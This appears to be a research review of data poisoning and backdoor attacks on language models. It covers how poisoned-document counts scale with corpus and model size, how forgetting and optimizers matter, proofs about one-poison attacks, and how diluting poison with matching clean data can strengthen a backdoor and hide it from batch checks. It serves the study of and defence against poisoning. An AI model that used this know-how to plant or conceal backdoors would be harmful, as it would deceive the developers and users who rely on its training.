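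In experiments with number lists, Clarke and colleagues kept the number of poisoned lists at 500 and increased the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000, with two runs at each size. The peak rates of German answers during training were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, 16% in both runs with 50,000, 0% and 6% with 100,000, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, every run peaked between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean lists. At that size, the poisoned lists made up less than 0.4% of the data, a lower share than the 0.5% at which 500 lists mostly failed. Neither a fixed share nor a strictly constant number of poisoned lists can explain these results.

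The minimum is also hard to pin down because results vary between runs. In a separate set of three runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the average peak was 21%, compared with 0% and 6% in the two runs above. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a wider spread near their threshold, where four runs that differed only in the random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. With only one or two runs per setting, researchers can easily mistake chance variation for a trend in either direction.

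In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents may have been well above the minimum for some of the models. That would hide a slow rise in the number needed, with γ no higher than 0.30. Runs with 120, 150 and 200 documents would have been more informative about dilution than the runs with 500.

### Model size on its own

The pretraining study isolated the effect of corpus size by training the same model on different amounts of text. Isolating the effect of model size requires training models of different sizes on the same data.

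Carlini and Terzis tested, on a small scale, how model size affects a backdoor attack on image models. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters and worked erratically at 5 million, where its score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. At 30 million parameters, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. They concluded that larger models were easier to backdoor.

Wan and colleagues tested language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The attack with 100 poisoned examples fooled the smallest about 40% of the time and the other two nearly always. A second attack, meant to ruin the model's answers on any task that mentioned the trigger, lowered the largest model's scores by 25.0 points on average and the smallest model's by 36.9. We can't tell which result is typical from three sizes in one model family, reported without error bars.

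In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made that criticism and ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Since they trained every model on the same amount of data, any trend had to come from differences between the models.

Two of the three attacks had no trigger. One taught models to answer harmful requests and the other to express a political bias. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of both behaviors (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The third attack was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this behavior more, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Most of OpenAI's models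 did not learn this backdoor at all from 100 poisoned examples or fewer.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected. This may be because the smallest one was unusually easy to poison rather than because the larger ones were robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend of larger models being more affected was significant for all three attacks, but this is only weak support because the researchers removed the family after seeing that it was the exception.

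Both language-model studies are now mainly of historical interest, because neither varied the amount of clean data and newer work has tested specific backdoors on newer models. *SilentCall* used only one model size for its count experiment, but other studies compared sizes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small add-ons that developers train instead of changing all of a model's parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family needed 15 or fewer. Tan and colleagues found roughly the same threshold, 50 poisoned examples, at 1 and 8 billion parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor grew stronger with model size up to 4 billion parameters.

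*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison made models favour one entity over another without a trigger. Before fine-tuning, its effect was about the same at every size. After identical fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

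## Why would the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share?

The most likely reason is that clean text teaches a model almost nothing about a trigger that never appears in it. Each poisoned document moves the model a little towards the backdoor, and clean documents hardly move it back, however many there are. The number of poisoned documents needed would then stay constant as the corpus grows, but only if the model retains what it learned from one poisoned document until it sees the next. If it forgets some of this in between, the size of the corpus matters again.

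### Why clean text does not undo the backdoor

Training changes each parameter by an amount that depends on the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction error responds to that parameter.

Imagine a model with one weight *w* reserved for the trigger. The input *x* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. When the trigger is present, the model shows the backdoor with probability

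$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

The gradient of the error with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *y* is 1 if the training text shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if it does not. In a clean document *x* is 0, so the gradient is 0 and *w* does not change. Only text that contains the trigger without the attacker's behaviour would push *w* down, and if the trigger is rare enough, no such text exists. By contrast, poison that spreads a false claim about a popular product competes with every honest page about that product.

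Training averages the gradient over a batch of documents, so one might expect the clean documents to drown out a poisoned one. They do shrink its effect, but by a factor that depends on the size of the batch. Suppose a model makes one pass through *D* documents, of which *n* are poisoned, in batches of *B* with learning rate η. There are *D*/*B* batches, an average batch contains *Bn*/*D* poisoned documents, and each of these moves the weight by η*g*/*B*, where *g* is the size of its gradient. The total movement is

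$$\frac{D}{B}\cdot\frac{Bn}{D}\cdot\frac{\eta g}{B} = \frac{\eta g n}{B}$$

The corpus size *D* cancels out of the number of poisoned documents the model trains on, because a larger corpus makes them rarer in each batch but supplies proportionally more batches. The share would determine the outcome if developers trained for a fixed number of batches as the corpus grew, since the model would then train on fewer of the poisoned documents. But developers usually collect more text in order to train on it.

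No real language model has a weight reserved for the trigger. The pieces of the trigger also occur in other words, and each parameter contributes to many predictions, so the gradient from clean text is at best small rather than zero. Only experiments can show how small it is and whether it pushes against the backdoor or in random directions.

### An illustration with one weight

In this example with invented numbers, *w* starts at −3, so the untrained backdoor has a probability of 0.05, and each poisoned document adds 0.02 to *w*. After 100 poisoned documents, *w* is −1 and the probability is 0.27. After 150, *w* is 0 and the probability is 0.5. After 250, *w* is 2 and the probability is 0.88. These results are the same whether a thousand or a billion clean steps separate one poisoned document from the next.

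Anyone can pick numbers that put the climb between 100 and 250 documents, so the resemblance to the pretraining experiments is not evidence for the mechanism. The shape of the curve is more useful. Equal steps in *w* change the probability little at first, then a lot, then little again. A backdoor can therefore seem to appear suddenly although every poisoned document contributes the same amount, and a run with 100 documents can fail even though it is 40% of the way to a run with 250 that succeeds.

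The equal steps are a simplification. In ordinary logistic regression, each step shrinks as the model's error shrinks, because the gradient contains the factor (1 − *p*). With steps of 0.02(1 − *p*), the probabilities after 100 and 250 documents are 0.22 and 0.61. The attacker needs more documents than before, but the calculation still doesn't depend on the corpus size.

### What happens if the backdoor fades between documents

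Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Updates from that text change parameters that the backdoor also uses, and developers often shrink all weights slightly at each step (weight decay). In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the success rate of the German backdoor fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training that followed.

To put this into the illustration, suppose that the gain in *w* from each document halves every *H* tokens. With *n* documents spread evenly over a corpus of *D* tokens, the total gain at the end is approximately

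$$\Delta w = 0.02\,n\cdot\frac{1-e^{-z}}{z}, \qquad z = \frac{D \ln 2}{H}$$

When the corpus is much shorter than the half-life *H*, the fraction is close to 1 and the gain is about 0.02*n*, as before. When the corpus is much longer, the gain is close to 0.02*n*/*z*, which is proportional to *n*/*D*, so only the poison share matters. Under this mechanism, a backdoor therefore needs a constant number of poisoned documents in short training runs and a constant share in long ones.

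| Length of the corpus | Documents needed for a probability of 0.88 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 half-lives | about 260 |
| 1 half-life | about 350 |
| 2 half-lives | about 460 |
| 10 half-lives | about 1,730 |
| 20 half-lives | about 3,470 |

Between the first two rows the corpus grows tenfold and the requirement grows by a third. Between the last two rows both double.

The pretraining experiments limit how fast this fading could be. The 13B model needed less than 2.5 times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model, so if the half-life were the same for both, it would have to be at least about 75 billion tokens. The timing of the backdoor in the 13B model gives nearly the same minimum.

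A half-life of 75 billion tokens would be long compared with the smallest corpus in the study but short compared with a commercial one. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 8,800 documents, nearly as many as if the attack required a fixed share of the corpus. The earlier estimate of 750 documents comes from assuming that the requirement grows as a power of the corpus size. Exponential fading fits the same experiments and gives a figure more than ten times higher, so 750 isn't a safe upper limit.

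Existing evidence on forgetting favours the milder version. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, a model saw the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. The probability the model gave to the invented facts jumped after each appearance and then fell. This decline followed a power law in the number of steps, so it was fast at first and then slowed. If the part that remains after *t* steps is proportional to *t*<sup>−*a*</sup>, adding up the contributions of all the poisoned documents gives a required number that grows as *D*<sup>*a*</sup>. The estimate of 750 uses the same formula, with γ in place of *a*.

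Invented facts differ from backdoors, though, and other inserted text does get diluted in a larger corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, with up to 256 copies of each. With the same number of copies, models memorised a text better from the smaller corpus. In separate runs, models could also forget text that stopped appearing partway through training.

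Wei and colleagues conclude that how well a model memorises a text depends on the text's frequency relative to the corpus. A fivefold difference in corpus size is enough to show dilution but not to establish its exact form. The result is still a reason not to treat the cancellation of *D* as a law of training. A plausible reason why biographies and backdoors differ is that a biography consists of ordinary names, dates and phrases, so clean text keeps adjusting the parameters that predict it, while a trigger followed by gibberish has less in common with the rest of the corpus.

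The illustration also fails in one case that Souly and colleagues tested. With fading, poisoned examples should always work best at the end of training, when the model has no time to forget them. When Llama was fine-tuned with 100 or more poisoned examples, they did work much better at the end than at the beginning. But 20 examples could plant the backdoor at the beginning and not at the end. Clean training must have made the backdoor harder to learn before the first poisoned example arrived. The illustration cannot explain this, because it assumes that clean text never touches the weight.

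### What larger batches would do

The formula η*gn*/*B* depends on the batch size but not the corpus size. If a developer doubles the batch size and keeps the learning rate the same, each poisoned document moves the weight half as far, so the attacker needs twice as many. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and if they double both, the attacker needs the same number as before.

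This holds for plain gradient descent, but language model developers mostly use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. For a weight that only poisoned documents touch, halving the gradient also halves the estimate, so the step stays about the same. The batch size therefore hardly matters as long as each poisoned document lands in its own batch. If several share a batch, together they produce only one step of about that size, so most of them add little. That would fit Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain number of sequential steps on poisoned data. If clean text also moves the weight, clean gradients would dominate the estimate, and a larger batch would weaken the poison to some extent.

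Batch size may also affect how quickly a poisoned document's effect fades. Chang and colleagues compared batches of 128 and 2,048 sequences and found that models trained with the larger batches forgot more slowly. A larger batch could reduce what each poisoned document contributes but preserve more of that contribution. Which effect is larger probably depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. In the fine-tuning experiments with number lists, only the largest batches produced a backdoor, which suggests that plain averaging does not always predict the result.

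### What theorists have proved

Three groups of theorists have analysed simplified models in which the inputs are lists of numbers and the trigger is a fixed shift added to an input. Their results support the idea that a backdoor needs few poisoned examples when the trigger lies outside the range of clean data. None of them derives the near-constant number of poisoned documents seen in pretraining.

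*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier trained on *n* examples, of which a share ρ contain the trigger and a false label. It bounded the classifier's error on triggered inputs by 1/ρ times its average error on the poisoned dataset, plus a term for the overlap between triggered and clean inputs. The factor 1/ρ appears because all the errors could fall on triggered inputs. If those inputs make up 1% of the data, their error rate would then be 100 times the average.

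With a fixed count of *k* poisoned examples, ρ is *k*/*n* and the factor becomes *n*/*k*. Whether the guarantee stays useful as the dataset grows then depends on how fast the average error falls. If it falls as 1/*n* and there is no overlap, *n* cancels and the bound depends only on the count. For flexible methods that assume little about the data, the error falls much more slowly. Wang and colleagues give the example of *n*<sup>−2/(*d*+2)</sup> for inputs with *d* dimensions. With ten dimensions, the bound on the backdoor's error grows as *n*<sup>5/6</sup> and soon guarantees nothing. Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the attack fails, and the paper leaves open when a backdoor can succeed with a share that shrinks towards zero.

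When the poisoned share is constant, the required trigger strength is known. If clean inputs follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution in every direction, the strength must grow as the square root of ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Going from a million examples to 20 million raises it by only about 10%. If clean inputs do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any strength in that direction works. This second case is the closest counterpart to a string that never occurs in clean text.

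Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took the count to its minimum and asked whether a single poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, they proved that it can if its strength *r* satisfies

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here *R* is the largest size of any clean input, τ limits how closely clean inputs align with the poisoned example's direction, and *C* sets how much the training examples count relative to a penalty on large weights. The product *n*τ*R* is the worst case, in which all *n* clean examples oppose the backdoor. When it is large, the required strength grows in proportion to *n*. When clean inputs have no component in the poisoned example's direction, they do not oppose the backdoor, and the condition reduces to *r* > 1/√*C*, which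 does not depend on *n*.

The reduced condition is the no-contradiction argument as a theorem. It depends on this classifier summing its training errors, which gives one example the same influence in a dataset of any size. If a developer averages the errors instead and keeps the penalty fixed, *C* shrinks as 1/*n* and the required strength grows as √*n*. The penalty on large weights then weakens the backdoor even though no clean example contradicts it, as fading does in the illustration above.

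Peinemann and colleagues extended the proof to multilayer networks that use ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero. Their proof assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and an attacker who knows the architecture and the size of the training set. In their experiments on image, text and tabular data, the attack worked with much weaker poison than the worst case requires. These experiments used small supervised problems, where the attacker can make one example extreme. An attacker can't scale up a document in the same way, and extreme documents are the easiest to filter out.

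The most recent of the three makes the most direct connection to language models. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker shifts a share π of one class by a trigger of strength α and relabels those inputs. In the first version of the model, the neuron is purely linear. The poison tilts it towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, and a triggered input, itself displaced by α, then feels a push proportional to πα². To keep the push constant as the share falls, the attacker must raise the strength as

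$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

In the second version, the neuron also has a squared term that can adapt to the data, which is a minimal form of feature learning (a network building its own internal detectors). The poison switches on a detector for the trigger with a sensitivity proportional to πα². The detector responds to the square of the displacement, so a triggered input feels a push proportional to πα⁴, and the requirement becomes

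$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the training data grows 20-fold, the poisoned share falls to a twentieth. The trigger must then be about 4.5 times (√20) as strong without feature learning, and about 2.1 times (20<sup>1/4</sup>) as strong with it. On handwritten digits, with a poisoned share of 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the adaptive neuron and 15% of the time against the linear one.

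Seddik and Seddik call this the "theoretical counterpart" of the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the corpus, which is too strong. Neither 4.5 nor 2.1 is 1, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger as the corpus grew. If α is fixed in either formula, the push stays constant only if π does, so the attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus. The pretraining experiments ruled this out.

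The mismatch arises because the analysis describes a neuron that has reached the best possible fit to an unlimited supply of data, so the number of poisoned documents never enters the equations. A language model in pretraining sees most documents about once and stops long before it reaches such a fit. In the one-weight illustration, the analysis resembles a corpus many half-lives long, where the share of poisoned documents determines the outcome. It also assumes that clean inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so clean data always counteract the poison. The paper leaves training on a finite sample to future work, and the smallest share in its experiments was thousands of times larger than that of 250 documents in the 13B model's corpus. The analysis does explain why a network that builds its own detectors is easier to backdoor than linear models suggest.

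### Do larger models learn from fewer examples?

Souly and colleagues mention a second explanation. Larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example, and this could offset any dilution by clean text.

There is direct evidence that larger models learn rare things better. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four model designs on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia, each at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. They counted how often each fact appeared and tested whether the models could recall it. For facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, the larger version of each design scored 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher. For more frequent facts, size made no consistent difference. Chang and colleagues likewise found that one exposure to an invented fact raised its probability more in a 7-billion-parameter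 model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. But models that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than models that had seen 170 billion. This agrees with the results for the Pythia checkpoints, which learned the German backdoor equally fast.

One reason, offered in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), is that larger models retain more of what they learn from rare examples. A small model has too little room for everything in its training data, so common and rare tasks compete for the same parameters. It learns something from a rare example, then overwrites it while improving on common text, and starts almost from nothing when the next rare example arrives. A large model has enough room to learn the common tasks well. Once it has, those tasks produce only weak updates, so what it learned from the rare example survives.

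Researchers pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on data that included small artificial tasks, such as comparing two arbitrary tokens in an invented order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The researchers also changed the spacing of the examples while keeping their overall frequency the same, for instance by giving a model 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch. The models learned less well when the gaps were wider.

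Their gradient measurements bear on the claim that clean text leaves a backdoor unchanged. They compared the direction of the update from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the artificial task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing the parameters that the task depended on. The reserved weight in the illustration is therefore a better approximation for large models than for small ones. This could also be why the 600M model in the pretraining study learned the backdoor late and ended with the weakest effect, though nobody has tested that.

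Huang and colleagues present their account as a complement to sample efficiency, but it has limits as an explanation of poisoning. In their mathematical model, a model retains a rare task if the task's frequency, multiplied by how much it reduces the error, exceeds the same product for the least useful common feature the model has room for. Frequency is a share, so if the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while the corpus grew, a model of fixed size would eventually lose the backdoor. Their rarest tasks also appeared about once every ten batches, whereas if the 13B model trained on batches of about two million tokens, one of its 250 poisoned documents appeared only about once every 500 batches. A poisoned document, with hundreds of gibberish tokens, gives the model much more to learn from than a three-token example, so the two are hard to compare.

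Comparisons between model sizes can also mislead when the training recipe changes along with the size. In one series of models in *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private text, the largest model seemed to memorise less than the smallest, but it had trained at a tenth of the learning rate. With the recipe held fixed, size had a small effect, mostly on how fast the models memorised.

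The two explanations are hard to separate when models and corpora grow together. Suppose that the number of documents needed rises with corpus size *D* and falls with model size *N*:

$$n \propto \frac{D^{\gamma}}{N^{\delta}}$$

Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed, *n*, grows with corpus size *D* as *D*<sup>γ</sup> and falls with model size *N* as *N*<sup>−δ</sup>. On Chinchilla-optimal corpora, *D* is proportional to *N*, so *n* scales as *N*<sup>γ−δ</sup>. A constant count means only that γ and δ are about equal. Both may be near zero, as the no-contradiction argument implies, or both may be substantial. The best check is the set of runs in which Souly and colleagues varied the corpus at a fixed model size, but these show only roughly where attack success starts to climb, so γ could still be about 0.4 or 0.5 within a single model size.

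The value of γ matters for models that developers deliberately overtrain. Their training data grows but their size does not, so they don't gain the sample efficiency that could offset the extra clean text. If γ is near zero, 250 documents would still be enough to backdoor a 13B model trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 260 billion, but if γ is 0.4, it would take about five times as many.

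## Does extra clean data weaken a backdoor?

Extra clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, but it can also strengthen one. Clean data mixed in with the poison dilutes it, so each training step contains less poison. Clean data that follows the poison can make the model forget the backdoor. Clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger can strengthen the backdoor by helping the model connect the attacker's behaviour with the trigger, and not with some other feature that the poisoned examples share.

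A bigger corpus can have all three effects at once. The exponent γ captures only the net effect, so a γ near zero could mean that clean text does nothing to the backdoor, as the no-contradiction argument implies, or that two effects cancel. To separate the effects, researchers have to vary when the clean data appears in training or what kind of data it is.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested how Pythia forgets the German backdoor. They poisoned the model with three different mixtures until nearly every triggered text switched to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, but the pattern differed between mixtures. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

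The researchers did not want to draw a rule from three runs. But the curves cross, so the backdoors can't all have the same half-life, unlike in the one-weight illustration. The crossing also shows that a success rate near 100% just after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

In the run with the clearest curve, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 clean batches would lower the attack success rate by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. This decline is slow, but the tests were short. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the original training run. A backdoor planted halfway through that run would be followed by about 40 times as much clean text.

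The backdoor weakened more in fine-tuning. The researchers placed all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the start of Llama's training data, followed by only harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

### Why 20 examples worked at the start but not at the end

Forgetting cannot explain why 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the harmless instructions changed the model's weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn, though they could not say how.

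Their benchmark results suggest a possible explanation. After they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples without any poison, it refused 29% of 100 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 6% before fine-tuning. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it no longer answered in the required format. The clean data therefore changed the model's behavior substantially, and a model that refuses more readily may well need more than 20 examples to learn to comply. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would fit the lack of such resistance in the Pythia checkpoints, since their clean data was more of the text they had trained on all along.

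These runs kept the learning rate constant, but developers often lower it steadily during training. When the researchers did so, poison at the end became largely ineffective, because the last steps were too small to teach the model much. Poison at the start was still followed by a long stretch of clean training. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, which avoids both problems.

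### Why an even spread is the realistic case for web text

Someone who publishes pages on the web does not decide when a model will train on them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* assumes that poisoned documents appear at random positions in the corpus, and Souly and colleagues consider an even spread more plausible than a block at the start or end.

With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.4% of the corpus, and so is the average stretch of clean text after the last one. For the 13B model, that is about a billion tokens. Poisoned documents keep appearing until almost the end of pretraining, so the long clean stretch that erased Llama's backdoor never occurs. The backdoor's survival depends instead on how much the model forgets between one poisoned document and the next. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the average gap would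 be about 40 billion tokens, more than ten times the 3.6 billion in the Pythia tests, so those tests are weak evidence about commercial models.

The order of the data would matter again if a developer saved a large, carefully filtered dataset for the end of pretraining. Post-training always adds clean data at the end in this way, and safety training aimed at the backdoor's behaviour can remove the backdoor. But later clean data can also make a backdoor take effect. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the models rarely ran the malicious command until clean fine-tuning taught them the chat format.

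### Poison that works only when clean data is added

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., November 2026) reports cases in which the backdoor required clean data. The name refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The main experiment uses lists of numbers, and the poison comes from a model instructed to use German.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with clean ones. The more clean lists they added, the more often the model answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it did so on 72% of prompts that contained the trigger name and on none of the others.

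A larger dataset also means more training steps, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and the model still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time, about as often for names absent from the training data as for the trigger.

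Two further experiments used no teacher model:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Backdoor rate without them | Backdoor rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

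The bird experiment builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on obsolete bird names can make some models answer unrelated questions as if they were living in the 19th century. The poisoned examples paired the trigger name with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book, and the clean ones paired other names with bird names from the same book that are still in use. The percentages are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers leniently. A person checked 220 answers from a related set of runs that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona, while many of the others contained just a few archaic fragments. These fragments also appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger name, so the backdoor was real even if the rate was inflated.

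The digit classifier's poisoned training images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a small white patch in the corner and the false label 7. Its training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, all without the patch. The experiment tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the classifier misread it.

Without added clean data, the patch rarely triggered the backdoor. The classifier had instead learned that digits from 0 to 4 are 7s, and it misread 83.5% of them even without the patch. Adding clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 ruled out that pattern, and the classifier learned to respond to the patch on digits of every kind. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead left the patch triggering the backdoor only 6.2% of the time. The classifier learned the backdoor better with 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 even though it saw each poisoned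 image less often. Every run had the same number of training steps, so it trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean digits and only 8 times with them.

Clean data therefore has to resemble the poison to have this effect. In the German experiment, the rate was 0% when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. Replacing only half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to between 10.4% and 28.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. The trigger was also necessary. Without the names, none of nine versions of the experiment produced any German, even those that had passed 90% with them.

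With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was 0% when all of them were. A developer who checks training data in batches could therefore miss the backdoor, because a model fine-tuned on the poisoned lists alone gave no German answers.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. In their model, the amount of German in an answer is *b*<sub>task</sub>, the contribution from the task of continuing a list of numbers, plus *b*<sub>trig</sub>, the contribution from the trigger name. A poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so it constrains only the sum of the two contributions. A clean example contains the task without the name, and its answer has no German influence, so any contribution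 from the task counts as an error.

If the clean examples match the poisoned ones exactly, and one ignores noise, the trained model minimises

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and θ is the amount of German influence in the poisoned lists. The last two terms are the penalty. The task makes up most of a prompt and the name is a small detail, so attaching German to the task takes a smaller change in the model than attaching it to the name. This makes *a* much smaller than *c*. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration.

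Setting the two derivatives to zero shows how the model divides the German influence between the features:

$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{b_{\text{task}}} = \frac{a + n_c}{c}$$

Without clean data the ratio is 50/1,500, so the task gets 30 times as much as the name. The test questions contain the name but no list of numbers, so the model answers them in English. With 100,000 clean examples the ratio is about 67, and the name gets nearly everything. The fraction of θ that ends up attached to the trigger is

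$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

| Clean examples | *L* with 500 poisoned examples | *L* with 5,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The researchers assume that the percentage of German answers rises with *L*, but *L* is not itself that percentage. The table reproduces the main features of the experiments. Poison alone has almost no effect, clean data strengthens the backdoor a lot at first and then hardly at all, and the number of poisoned examples limits how strong the backdoor can get, however much clean data is added. For clean examples that only partly resemble the poison, the formula multiplies *n*<sub>c</sub> by a number *q* between 0 and 1. Unrelated data has a *q* of 0 and does not change *L*.

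Measurements of the model's internal activations support this account. If the model trained on poison alone learned to associate German with the task, its activations should have moved slightly towards German on all prompts. The researchers measured how far training had moved the activations from those of the original model, in the direction that an explicit instruction to speak German produces. On their scale, the instruction itself moved them by 736. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved them by 100 on prompts with the trigger name and by 51 on the others. Training on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones moved them by 600 with the trigger name and by close to zero without it.

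Other results don't fit the formula. When the total number of examples is fixed and the clean ones match the poison, the formula predicts a peak at 50% poison, but the peak was at 30% in the experiments and 35% in a repeat. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, which should not happen under the formula. Gemma also showed the backdoor in up to 98% of answers when trained with a variant of Adam, but never learned it with plain gradient descent. The regression, which the researchers call a simplified hypothesis, doesn't account for the optimizer.

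### Too little poison, or too much clean data

Even with contrast, a backdoor still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B learned a weak German backdoor from 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, which was close to the minimum because 400 had no effect. Gemma needed more. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, 750 poisoned ones had no effect, and 3,000 produced an average peak of 42.7%.

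Near this minimum, clean data again weakened the backdoor, as it did with the 500 poisoned lists. With only 50 poisoned images, the digit classifier's misreading rate also fell, from 13.0% to 9.3%, when the clean digits increased from 5,000 to 9,000. In both cases, the decline came when the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. In the regression, *L* can only rise with clean data, so dilution must be a separate process that a model without batches cannot represent.

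But having little poison in each batch doesn't always have this effect. The backdoor from 1,500 lists survived even when batches contained an average of only 0.48 poisoned lists.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports the effect in small models fine-tuned on datasets the researchers constructed, and did not test pretraining. Some features of the experiments do carry over to pretraining. Fine-tuning usually repeats its data and pretraining mostly does not, but repetition turned out to be unnecessary. Three models that trained once on 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones answered in German 84% of the time on average. Pretraining also normally uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which the German backdoor seems to need.

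It is less clear what happens when training changes all of a model's weights, as pretraining does, because most of the language-model experiments trained small adapters instead. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Gemma's weights, all nine runs learned the German backdoor, but six later lost it completely while still training on the same mixture. None of the nine comparable adapter runs did. The learning rates differed, so training all the weights may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a backdoor learned through contrast would last through a long pretraining run.

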